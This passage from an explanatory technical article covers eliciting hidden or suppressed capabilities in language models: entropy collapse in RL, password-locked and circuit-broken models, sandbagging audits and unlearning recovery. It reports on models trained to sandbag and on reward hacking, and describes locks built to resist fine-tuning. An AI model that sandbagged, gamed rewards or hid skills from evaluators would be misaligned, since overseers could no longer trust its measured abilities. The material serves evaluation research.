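### When every answer gets the same score

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gain. One is that the over-tuned model's answers vary too little. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, using a quantity called the advantage:

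advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If one of eight answers is correct, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38, so training makes the correct answer more likely. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no gradient from the reward.

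A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a probability of 0.98⁸, about 0.85, of failing all eight attempts. At a success rate of 20%, the probability falls to 0.8⁸, about 0.17. Liu and colleagues used 512 problems in each batch. At a 2% success rate on every problem, only about 76 of them would provide any signal, compared with about 426 at 20%.

How much reinforcement learning can improve a model depends on how its successes are spread across problems, as well as on its average success rate. Suppose two models both score 15% on a test. One solves every problem 15% of the time, so about 73% of its groups of eight sampled answers contain both right and wrong answers. The other always solves the same 15% of the problems and never solves the rest, so none of its groups are mixed. Reinforcement learning can improve the first model but gets no training signal from the second. Overconfidence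 pushes a model toward the second case.

The usual measure of this confidence is entropy. At each step, a language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is:

H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The two-epoch copy had an average entropy of 0.184 and the 32-epoch copy 0.024. In a choice between just two tokens, these values correspond to probabilities of about 95.5% and 99.6% for the more likely token. If every token in a 100-token answer were such a choice, the two-epoch copy would pick the more likely token every time in about 1% of answers, and the 32-epoch copy in about 70%. This is only a rough illustration, because real models have almost no entropy at most tokens and much more at a few.

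On MATH-500, one of the math tests, the two copies scored about the same with a single attempt, 15.2% and 15.8%. Allowing several attempts and counting any success added 15.3 points for the two-epoch copy but only 11.2 for the 32-epoch copy, so the 32-epoch copy had fewer new successes for reinforcement learning to find. The words where over-tuning had reduced entropy most were mainly logical connectives, where an argument can change direction.

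An evaluator can partly compensate by sampling more answers. With 64 attempts instead of eight, a model with a 2% success rate fails them all only about 27% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because correct examples provide a gradient even if the model never succeeds on its own. The result from Liu and colleagues is a reason to distrust a failed attempt to bring out a skill by reinforcement learning. But they tested only reinforcement learning in the second stage, so it is not evidence that the same model would fail to learn from correct examples.

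*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model whose MATH-500 score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 of a long reinforcement learning run to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final result in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around that time had no differences in reward to learn from, and the score stayed near zero. Anyone who first tested the model at step 4,000 and continued the same training would have seen no sign of the ability it had shown 400 steps earlier.

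### Entropy collapse during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning itself also lowers entropy, which matters for models that have already had a lot of this training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on math and programming problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%, so the remaining two-thirds of training brought little further improvement.

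The researchers fitted the relationship between performance, R, and entropy, H, with a simple curve:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and performance reaches its maximum, b − a. For example, if a were 20 and b were 70, a model would score about 37 at an entropy of 0.5, about 48 at 0.1, and 50 at zero.

Entropy falls because training mostly rewards what the model already prefers. If a token with a probability of 90% appears in a better-than-average answer, the update raises its probability and leaves less for the alternatives. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy. Cui and colleagues found that the first effect outweighed the second throughout training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause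 of the fall in entropy.

Low entropy could stop a model from improving, or it could be a by-product of the model having learned all it can. To find out which, Cui and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse in entropy by limiting updates on the tokens that contributed most to it. The better of their two methods, KL-Cov, kept entropy over ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did at the point where GRPO levelled off, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), their summary for a widely used training library. KL-Cov raised the average score from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Low entropy therefore limited learning, at least in the larger model.

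Much of the collapse depends on the training method. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the collapse can be prevented with a suitable choice of clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Sampling at a higher temperature only delays the collapse, according to findings by Luo and others cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). An evaluator whose reinforcement learning stalls should therefore try other settings before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

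Low entropy doesn't reliably indicate poor performance either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one algorithm brought entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500, not far below the best result of 77.2%. The run that fell from 60.8% to 0.2% used Clip-Cov, the other of the two methods Cui and colleagues designed to prevent entropy collapse.

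These experiments measured entropy and progress on the tasks the models were training on. A model that always solves equations the same way may still be uncertain, and therefore trainable, in another field. Someone testing a math-trained model for biology skills would need to measure its entropy on biology questions.

### Large gradients, little movement

Liu and colleagues also blame a sharp loss landscape, meaning one with high curvature, which raises sensitivity in the formula discussed for OLMo-1B. Two epochs of fine-tuning changed the weights moderately and fairly evenly. After 32 epochs, the changes were much larger, and a small share of the weights had moved extremely far from their base values.

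During reinforcement learning, the over-tuned copy had larger gradients than the two-epoch copy, but its weights moved less and its rewards improved less. The researchers capped the overall size of the gradient and used AdamW, a training algorithm that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Large gradients therefore don't produce correspondingly large steps, as they would if each step were just the learning rate times the gradient. If the gradients also pointed in different directions from one batch to the next, the steps would largely cancel out. That would explain why the weights moved less, but the paper doesn't test it.

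The evidence for a sharp landscape is less direct than the evidence for overconfidence. Liu and colleagues infer sharpness from the size of the weight changes and the behavior of the gradients, without a noise test like the one on OLMo-1B. Sharpness and low entropy also appeared in the same copy, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the smaller gain.

### A repair that takes three minutes

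Liu and colleagues' repair, Rejuvenation, moves the over-tuned model partway back to its base model before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Average the two models, weight by weight. A weight that fine-tuning had moved from 0.20 to 0.60 becomes 0.40.
2. Run the base model and the over-tuned model on the same sample answers, and find the tokens where their entropy differs most.
3. Estimate how much each neuron adds to the over-tuned model's score for those tokens, and mark the top 1% for each token.
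4. Return the marked neurons to their base values. If the weight in the example belongs to one of them, it goes back to 0.20.

The procedure took three minutes on one GPU for EvoLM-4B and under five for Qwen3-8B. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the repaired EvoLM-4B averaged 17.5, compared with 14.9 without the repair and 17.0 for the two-epoch copy. On math, it closed 2.2 points of the 2.5-point gap to the two-epoch copy, a recovery fraction of 0.88. The repaired Qwen3-8B rose from 70.3% to 77.0% on retail requests, close to the moderately tuned copy's 78.3%.

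The 12.1-point gain in the table overstates the benefit. The repair lowered the over-tuned EvoLM-4B's average score from 10.0 to 5.4, so 4.6 points of the gain only made up for that loss. Compared with the original 10.0, repair and reinforcement learning together added 7.5 points, while reinforcement learning alone added 4.9.

Simple averaging accounts for most of the benefit, since the model reached 17.0 without the neuron reset. Resetting the top 1% of neurons raised the score to 17.5, but resetting 0.5% or 4% lowered it to 16.7 and 15.6, respectively. The researchers compared these settings on the same tests they used for the main results, so the extra half-point could be due to chance.

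The repair also affected the two-epoch copy, which had no obvious damage. It lowered the copy's math score after reinforcement learning from 20.0 to 18.9 and raised its score on the other tests from 14.1 to 16.3. Some of the benefit may therefore come from staying closer to the base model, whether or not the fine-tuned model was damaged.

Averaging the over-tuned weights equally with the base weights takes little compute and added no math training, yet the same reinforcement learning then achieved a better result. The damage was therefore not permanent for anyone who had the base weights, and the smaller gain from the over-tuned copy was a poor guide to what this model could learn. But because half of each averaged weight came from the base model, the experiment doesn't show that the over-tuned weights still contained everything needed for recovery.

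If reinforcement learning fails on the post-trained model, evaluators who also have the base model can check the result by averaging the two models' weights and trying again. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the base model, which outsiders lack when a developer publishes only the post-trained version.

### Tuning the base model instead

Another way to use the base weights is to fine-tune the base model and transfer the result. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, compared this with tuning the instruct model directly. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has post-trained to follow instructions. Their method calculates how fine-tuning changes each weight of the base model and adds the same change to the instruct model:

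new instruct weight = instruct weight + (tuned base weight − base weight)

This is possible because the two versions are very similar. For Llama-3.1-8B, the total difference between their weights was only 1.6% of the two models' combined weight size. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* found that fine-tuning changes can even carry over between model versions. Adding the changes from Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced a model that outperformed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

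Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 general instruction examples and averaged their scores on 19 tests of math, programming and knowledge:

| Model | Untouched instruct model | Tuned directly | Tuned through the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

Direct tuning made the three Qwen3 models worse but improved Llama-3.1-8B almost as much as tuning through the base model did. The effect of post-training therefore varies by model.

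The Qwen3-8B instruct model learned the training examples nearly as well as the base model, even though its scores on existing skills fell. Its loss on the examples started 22.6% above the base model's and ended only 2.4% above it. The declines therefore fit high sensitivity better than low plasticity.

Chart-reading tests support this interpretation. The researchers used 10,000 questions about charts to train instruct models that accept images, then scored the models on a separate chart test. Direct tuning raised the score of the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision from 22.1 to 74.4, slightly more than tuning through the base model did. For Gemma-3-27B, direct tuning raised the score from 41.9 to 60.3, while tuning through the base model raised it to 63.8. Ordinary post-training had not stopped these models from learning, though it may have limited Gemma's gain.

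When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming examples, its average programming score fell from 72.7 to 67.4 with direct tuning but rose to 73.5 with tuning through the base model. An evaluator who saw only the first result might think the model could not do any better at programming. However, the comparison used LoRA with a single, fairly high learning rate of 0.0002, and Rofin and colleagues found that high rates do extra damage to existing skills. A lower rate might have prevented some of the decline.

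### Identical copies with different rewards

Some post-training can make a model learn faster. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical model copies in which one copy's rewards depended on its answers and the other's did not. This yoked design comes from animal experiments in which one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks whatever it did.

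Schulz trained pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, updating only part of the last four layers. The copies played a text game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights and trained both copies on the same game with new answer symbols, once for each of the four possible answer sequences.

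The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved by 4.02 percentage points more than the copies they were paired with, measured as expected reward averaged over the course of learning. They did better in all eight pairs. The advantage was 3.02 points across eight newly trained starting models and 3.90 points across four starting versions of Qwen3-1.7B.

A third group of copies, trained without game rewards, helped show whether one kind of reward had improved learning or the other had harmed it. Copies whose rewards depended on their own answers gained 3.81 points more than this group, so those rewards had made the models learn faster. Copies that received their twin's rewards gained 0.56 points more, a difference compatible with zero, which suggests that arbitrary rewards had done little or no harm.

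The two copies had also practiced different answers, which could explain the advantage. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment with 16 pairs, in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's followed randomly chosen answers. Both then learned a new game with three choices in a row. The copy with consistent rewards did better in all 16 pairs, gaining an average of 8.67 points more.

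In the first experiment, the faster learners had become almost certain of the rewarded answer in the old game, giving it in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds. So overconfidence on one task needn't slow a model's learning of another. But the later tests didn't require the model to find rare successes, because one calculated the expected reward directly from the model's probabilities and the other trained on correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to find successes by sampling, as it did in the experiments on over-tuned models.

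The games were tiny and the first stage of training was short, so the results may not hold for large models after long post-training. The benefit was also in how fast the models learned. In the first experiment, both copies in a pair came close to the maximum score after 16 updates, so an evaluator who trained them for that long would have judged them the same.

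## Password-locked models: recovering a skill hidden by training

When fine-tuning fails to bring out a skill, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or the training was inadequate. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by hiding a skill themselves. They train a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, then try to fine-tune it to do the task well without the password. Because the password still works, they know that the skill is in the weights and that a failed fine-tune is a false negative.

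*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and found that a few correct examples were often enough to restore the skill. Most later experiments have had similar results, including one on a post-trained model with 70 billion parameters. But in some cases, fine-tuning has recovered little of a skill that the model demonstrably still had.

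### How the lock works

Making a lock takes a capable model and a much weaker one. The experimenters train the capable model on two sets of examples:

- If the prompt contains the password, the example answer is a good one.
- If it doesn't, the example answer comes from the weak model.

The capable model thus learns to imitate the weak one unless it sees the password. As the password, Greenblatt and colleagues placed the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" before and after the problem. Four-fifths of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a series of chess moves or a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn to recognize the right one.

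| Task | Locked model | Weak model | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek 7B, coding version | Pythia-1B | 3,837 |
| Competition math (MATH) | DeepSeek 7B, math version | Pythia-1B | 12,500 |
| Explaining mistakes in programs | DeepSeek 7B, coding version | Pythia-1B | 3,726 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 |

The researchers used separate problems for locking, recovery training and testing, so a model could not score well by repeating answers it had seen in training.

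### A few examples, many passes

On the three tasks that require long answers, a single correct example often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. GPT-4 wrote the programming and math examples, so the examples didn't need to match the locked models' own style. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one-letter answers contain less information and are easier to memorize.

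When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on a single example, they still made many passes over it. They tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and reported whichever number gave the best average test score, which slightly overstates how well the method works. Fine-tuning worked much less well in these experiments with too few passes or a poor learning rate, so a hurried evaluator could have missed a skill that one example was enough to restore.

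The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from the weaker Llama-7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their performance with the password, however many examples they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which used examples written by an earlier Claude. On the task of explaining mistakes in programs, even good reference answers left a large gap. Training on answers from the strong model used to create the lock closed that gap, which probably arose because the locked model could not imitate the reference answers well.

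Recovery usually spread beyond the subjects used in training. Models trained on 512 examples from one area of math or one group of school subjects generally did about as well in the other areas as models trained on examples from all of them, though results on MMLU varied by subject. Training on programming also helped restore math in a model with both skills locked. Recovery spread between areas even when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

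In a control experiment, the researchers trained locked models on more answers from the weak model, which were no better than those the models already imitated. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The gains were much smaller than those from training on correct examples, but they suggest that some of these locks weaken under almost any further training.

### Scores without correct examples

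Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In the simplest version, a locked model answered 640 problems, a program marked each answer right or wrong, and the model trained on the best 64. Greenblatt and colleagues repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the performance at writing programs and explaining mistakes but did worse on math. Pythia-1B is so bad at math that a model imitating it rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce, the same obstacle that over-tuned checkpoints face. When the researchers instead locked a model to produce random tokens, it gave almost no correct answers to reinforce.

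A short round of supervised fine-tuning on mediocre examples often made the later reinforcement learning faster. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to sandbag, or perform below their ability in a test. They found that harder problems in math, science and programming required both methods. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task better. Supervised fine-tuning alone fell short when the examples came from a much weaker model. Together, the two recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even with examples from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. The examples got the model to attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then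 reward.

### One example on a 70-billion-parameter model

The 2024 experiments mostly used 7-billion-parameter models whose main earlier training was pretraining. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests the suspicion about heavy post-training more directly. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, two of which it had locked to underperform on certain tests, and a blue team had to identify those two. Both locked models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained.

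Training on one correct example of the relevant test restored both models' full performance, so post-training followed by a lock had not made the hidden skill hard to recover. But the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had no lock. A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a skill had been hidden.

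Training the locked models on tests where they already performed at full ability had little effect on the locked skills. Greenblatt and colleagues did find transfer, but their training examples came from areas that were themselves locked. Training may need examples that contradict the locked behavior, because there is little to correct on a task the model already does well. Training the models not to refuse requests was also ineffective, since a locked model gives a wrong answer rather than refusing.

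### Why so few examples can be enough

A password lock may be easy to remove because it changes very little inside the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested this on 11 locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy.

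The researchers then restored the skill without any training. They compared the model's internal state, a long list of numbers passed from layer to layer, with and without the password. The average difference between the two defines a direction, and a state's position along it indicates whether the lock is active. In the following formula, h is the state, v is a list of numbers describing the direction, with length 1, and t is the average position when the password is present:

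new h = h − (h · v)v + tv

The edit replaces the state's position along v with the unlocked position, t, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. For example, if the state were just (−3, 7), with v = (1, 0) and t = 5, the edited state would be (5, 7). Making this edit at five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in each of the 11 models.

In the smallest model, Le and colleagues moved the state along the direction from its locked position toward the unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance, then rose steeply at about 61% of the way. If fine-tuning moves the model gradually along the same direction, a short run might show no improvement and a slightly longer one nearly full recovery. Results would then also vary greatly from run to run when training is barely sufficient. This is a conjecture, because Le and colleagues edited the states directly and did not track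 them during training.

### When five examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning

The Mistral models that complicate these findings come from *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Hofstätter and others compared ways of bringing out hidden skills. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked in some cases, but only fine-tuning worked on programming, and the researchers recommended it. They also built a stronger lock by adding circuit breaking, which alters a model's internal states as well as its answers.

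*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes how to build such a lock. The experimenter first trains an ordinary password lock. A second round of training then changes the states in a band of middle layers whenever the password is absent, pushing them toward low cosine similarity with their previous values. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because every layer in the band makes its own change, correcting one layer isn't enough.

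Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried several methods on the Mistral models. Their own method finds attention heads whose connections to other heads weaken under the lock, switches them off, and trains small replacements for their output. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five trials for methods that involve training:

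| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |
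| Replacing selected heads | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.7 | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 39.2 ± 5.8 |

On the two password-locked models, fine-tuning did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt, so an evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated both. On the circuit-broken base model, LoRA fine-tuning did better, scoring 55.2% compared with 26.8% for five examples in the prompt. Neither method is a reliable check on its own. A hidden skill is at least as strong as the best score any method gets from the model, so the sensible estimate is the highest score from several methods.

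The comparison doesn't include the models' scores with the password or their locked scores, so the exact fraction of skill recovered can't be calculated. Upper limits can be, assuming that the password brings out at least as much skill as five examples do. The fraction is highest if the locked model originally scored zero, which for LoRA gives at most 39.2 ÷ 57.8, or 0.68, for the base version and 21.5 ÷ 51.4, or 0.42, for the instruct version. If the locked base model had scored 20%, its limit would fall to (39.2 − 20) ÷ (57.8 − 20), or 0.51. These limits are far below the values of 0.90 and above that Le and colleagues found.

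The training budget is a likely reason. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues used four examples to train models prompted to underperform. They used 400 MMLU questions to supply all examples and choose all settings. They don't say separately how many examples they used for the locked Mistral models. In the main experiments, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on four examples worked in some runs and was nearly useless in others, giving an average ARC score of 77.0% with a standard deviation of 32 points. With 16 examples, the average was 91.8% and the standard deviation was 1 point.

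### Did post-training damage the instruct model?

Fine-tuning brought the password-locked instruct model to 21.5%, compared with 39.2% for the base model. The instruct model also scored lower after fine-tuning in the other three comparisons in the table. Mistral's post-training may have made the instruct version harder to train.

Training doesn't explain all of the difference. With five examples in the prompt, the instruct version already scored 6.5 points lower, which suggests that it had less hidden skill to recover on this test. The results also varied widely. The difference for LoRA is 17.8 points, with a standard error of about 7. For full fine-tuning, it is 10.4 points with a standard error of about 8, which could easily be chance.

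The instruct version's average of 21.5% is also suspiciously low, since guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%. These models were trained to give wrong answers without the password, so a score below chance suggests that the lock was still partly working, or that the grading program could not read the format of the answers. Locks that imitate a weak model, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, don't produce this sign.

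Another result makes it unlikely that the instruct version had lost the skill. Le and colleagues applied their edit to the password-locked Mistral models released with *The Elicitation Game* and recovered 99% of the gap for the instruct version and 94% for the base version. The head-replacement method also brought the two Mistral versions to almost the same score. This is evidence that the skill was intact, but not that plasticity was normal, because switching off the selected heads had already produced scores of 57.6% and 51.4% before any replacements were trained.

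The circuit-breaking results also fit poorly with the idea that more training makes a model less trainable. The kind of lock evidently mattered more than the amount of training. Circuit breaking adds a round of training designed to resist recovery, yet LoRA scores were 16 points higher on the circuit-broken base model than on the password-locked one. For the instruct model, the difference was 12.5 points.

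Several ordinary explanations remain for the instruct version's low scores:

- **Learning rate and number of passes.** Settings that suit the base model may be too weak or too strong for the instruct model, especially with very few examples.
- **Data format.** An instruct model has learned to answer in a conversation with special markers. Examples in another layout may train it on a format that the test doesn't use.
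- **Too few examples.** An unlucky choice of examples can decide the result when there are only a handful.
- **The lock itself.** The instruct model may have learned its lock more firmly, since both locks came from further training of different starting models.

The Mistral experiments did not include the plasticity test described earlier, which would compare unlocked versions of both models on a task new to them.

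### How format can decide the result

In the earlier chess example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to choose moves using two layouts. One presented the game so far as a single block of standard notation, and the other as alternating messages in a conversation. A human player could convert one into the other by skipping a few lines.

Before fine-tuning, small changes in the instructions had large effects. Among the prompts that almost always produced a valid chess move, the share of moves that were illegal in the current position ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences between wordings. The five models trained on single-block games chose very similar moves, while the models trained on conversations still made illegal moves more often. None of the fine-tuned models matched a related version of GPT-3.5 that continues plain text. Without any fine-tuning,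 that version made illegal moves in only about 0.1% to 0.25% of positions.

An evaluator who tried only the conversation layout would have underestimated GPT-3.5 at chess. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning can't overcome the layout. The researchers trained through OpenAI's service, which may adjust only a small part of the model, and more examples or a better learning rate might have closed the gap. One failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a skill is missing, because another reasonable combination of layout, examples and settings might recover it.

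The format of the training prompts can also affect whether prompting opens a lock. For MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues trained their lock on prompts that contained a correctly answered question, so that such an example would not open it. A lock trained only on bare questions may fail when the prompt contains five worked examples, because the model never learned to underperform on such prompts.

Measured recovery also depends on the form of the answer. On one of the released circuit-broken models, the edit by Le and colleagues appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% when they counted only answers that were both correct and coherent. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate recovery as well as understate it.

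### A lock that fine-tuning did not open

The clearest false negative comes from a circuit-broken lock that Le and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, compared with 102% for an ordinary password lock on the same model. With the password, the circuit-broken model was still within four percentage points of the original model's accuracy. Removing the small set of added weights that did the rerouting also restored the ordinary lock.

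This matches the suspicion that fine-tuning can fail to bring out an intact skill. But the result comes from one small model, and more examples or longer training might have worked. Circuit breaking can defeat a particular fine-tuning recipe, but it doesn't always do so. On the circuit-broken Mistral base model, full fine-tuning reached 58.4%, close to the 60.8% from starting the answer for the model.

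Tan and colleagues confirmed that the skill survives in larger circuit-broken models. They ran three models with seven or eight billion parameters on the password alone, stored the information each attention layer kept about it, and inserted this into later runs that lacked the password. All three regained their full performance. The method is mainly useful for research on locks because it needs a password to copy from, although the password's exact wording mattered surprisingly little.

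### From artificial locks to ordinary post-training

Password locks make a skill easier to recover than ordinary post-training does. To create a lock, experimenters keep training the model to use the hidden skill when the password is present. Ordinary post-training doesn't maintain skills that the developer neglects, so it may erase them rather than hide them. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the continued practice could make the skill unusually prominent inside the model, and so easier to bring out than a skill hidden by accident.

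Locks are also smaller interventions than commercial post-training, which uses far more data and affects many behaviors at once. Le and colleagues trained theirs with LoRA in three passes over 160 to 240 questions. To test whether a more deeply trained lock is harder to remove, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with 18 million parameters that applied a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the lock from the beginning, while others learned the task first and the lock later. Those locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to recover to the same level. Among those locked later, more lock training also made recovery harder. Even so, deeper locking did not prevent recovery in this toy task.

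Ordinary post-training may also spread its effects more widely than a lock on multiple-choice answers. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models underperform while writing free text, which spread the suppression across the whole answer. In three of four successful runs, no edit of the kind described above recovered the skill without making the model less fluent. They didn't report whether fine-tuning would have recovered the skill in these models.

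Despite these differences, evaluators can use password locks to test a fine-tuning recipe. They can lock a known skill in a copy of the model they are examining and measure how often the planned training restores it. That share estimates the success rate in the earlier probability example. If the recipe fails to restore the locked skill, its failure to recover the skill of real interest is only weak evidence that the model lacks that skill. Success on the locked skill is less conclusive, because the lock may be easier to undo than the effects of ordinary post-training.

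## Unlearned and filtered models: suppressed knowledge versus missing knowledge

Without a password lock, an evaluator usually doesn't know whether a skill is still in the weights. If the score rises after fine-tuning, the model may already have had the knowledge, or it may have learned it from the training examples.

Experiments on unlearned and filtered models help distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. In machine unlearning, researchers train a finished model to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest, then test whether the chosen knowledge is gone. In pretraining data filtering, they remove documents on a subject before training begins, so they know the model had little chance to learn it.

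### Training on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took a set of independent facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining on the first fact helps the model answer a question about the second, the second answer must have survived in the weights.

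They define complete removal with a formula from information theory:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer to a question. The mutual information, I, measures how much information the weights contain about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, successful unlearning should have produced the same weights, apart from random variation in training. Nobody can calculate the mutual information directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used accuracy on the held-out facts as a substitute.

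Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of questions:

- **Years:** events of the 20th century and when they happened.
- **MMLU:** general knowledge, grouped into categories with little overlap.
- **WMDP:** questions related to dangerous knowledge, without near-duplicates.
- **Birthdays:** invented people with random years of birth, which the researchers first taught to the model by fine-tuning.

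They tried three unlearning methods, then retrained each unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts while keeping its loss on other text low. RMU disturbs the model's internal states when it processes unwanted material. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For the main comparison, they chose settings that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

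For the three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the held-out questions. Deeb and Roger calculated this share as:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

The recovery rate differs from the recovery fraction used earlier because it doesn't subtract the score before retraining. The questions had four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If the original model scores 80% and retraining raises the unlearned model's score from 25% to 70.4%, the recovery rate is 0.88, but the recovery fraction is (70.4 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25), or about 0.83. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 0.31. Even after subtracting the score before retraining, most of the knowledge had survived.

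Retraining still recovered most of the held-out dates even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%. At that strength, RMU had badly damaged the model's other knowledge without removing most of the knowledge it targeted.

The invented birthdays were an exception. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods, so those models answered fewer than 35% of the held-out questions correctly. A Llama model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so little usable knowledge seems to have survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse than knowledge from pretraining. If so, later training could erase skills learned in post-training more easily than skills learned in pretraining, but the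 evidence comes from only one artificial dataset.

The control also depends heavily on the facts being independent. In an earlier version of the birthday data, some names appeared more than once with different years, and retraining did seem to recover the birthdays. The result changed after a reviewer asked about duplicates and the researchers removed them.

A high score on held-out facts after retraining is strong evidence that the knowledge survived. A low score is weaker evidence that it is gone, because retraining on some facts may not recover others if the model hides each one in a different part of its network. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by training the first half of a model's layers on birthdays and the second half to hide only some of them. Retraining still raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. This test is less useful for broad skills such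 as programming, which don't divide neatly into independent facts.

These results date from October 2024, and some newer unlearning methods do better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an unlearned model on two of five topics and tested it with 60 questions about the other three. The model answered three correctly after 200 training steps and nine after 1,000. However, a different relearning run raised the score to 58%. Rounding the weights can also bring back unlearned knowledge without retraining.

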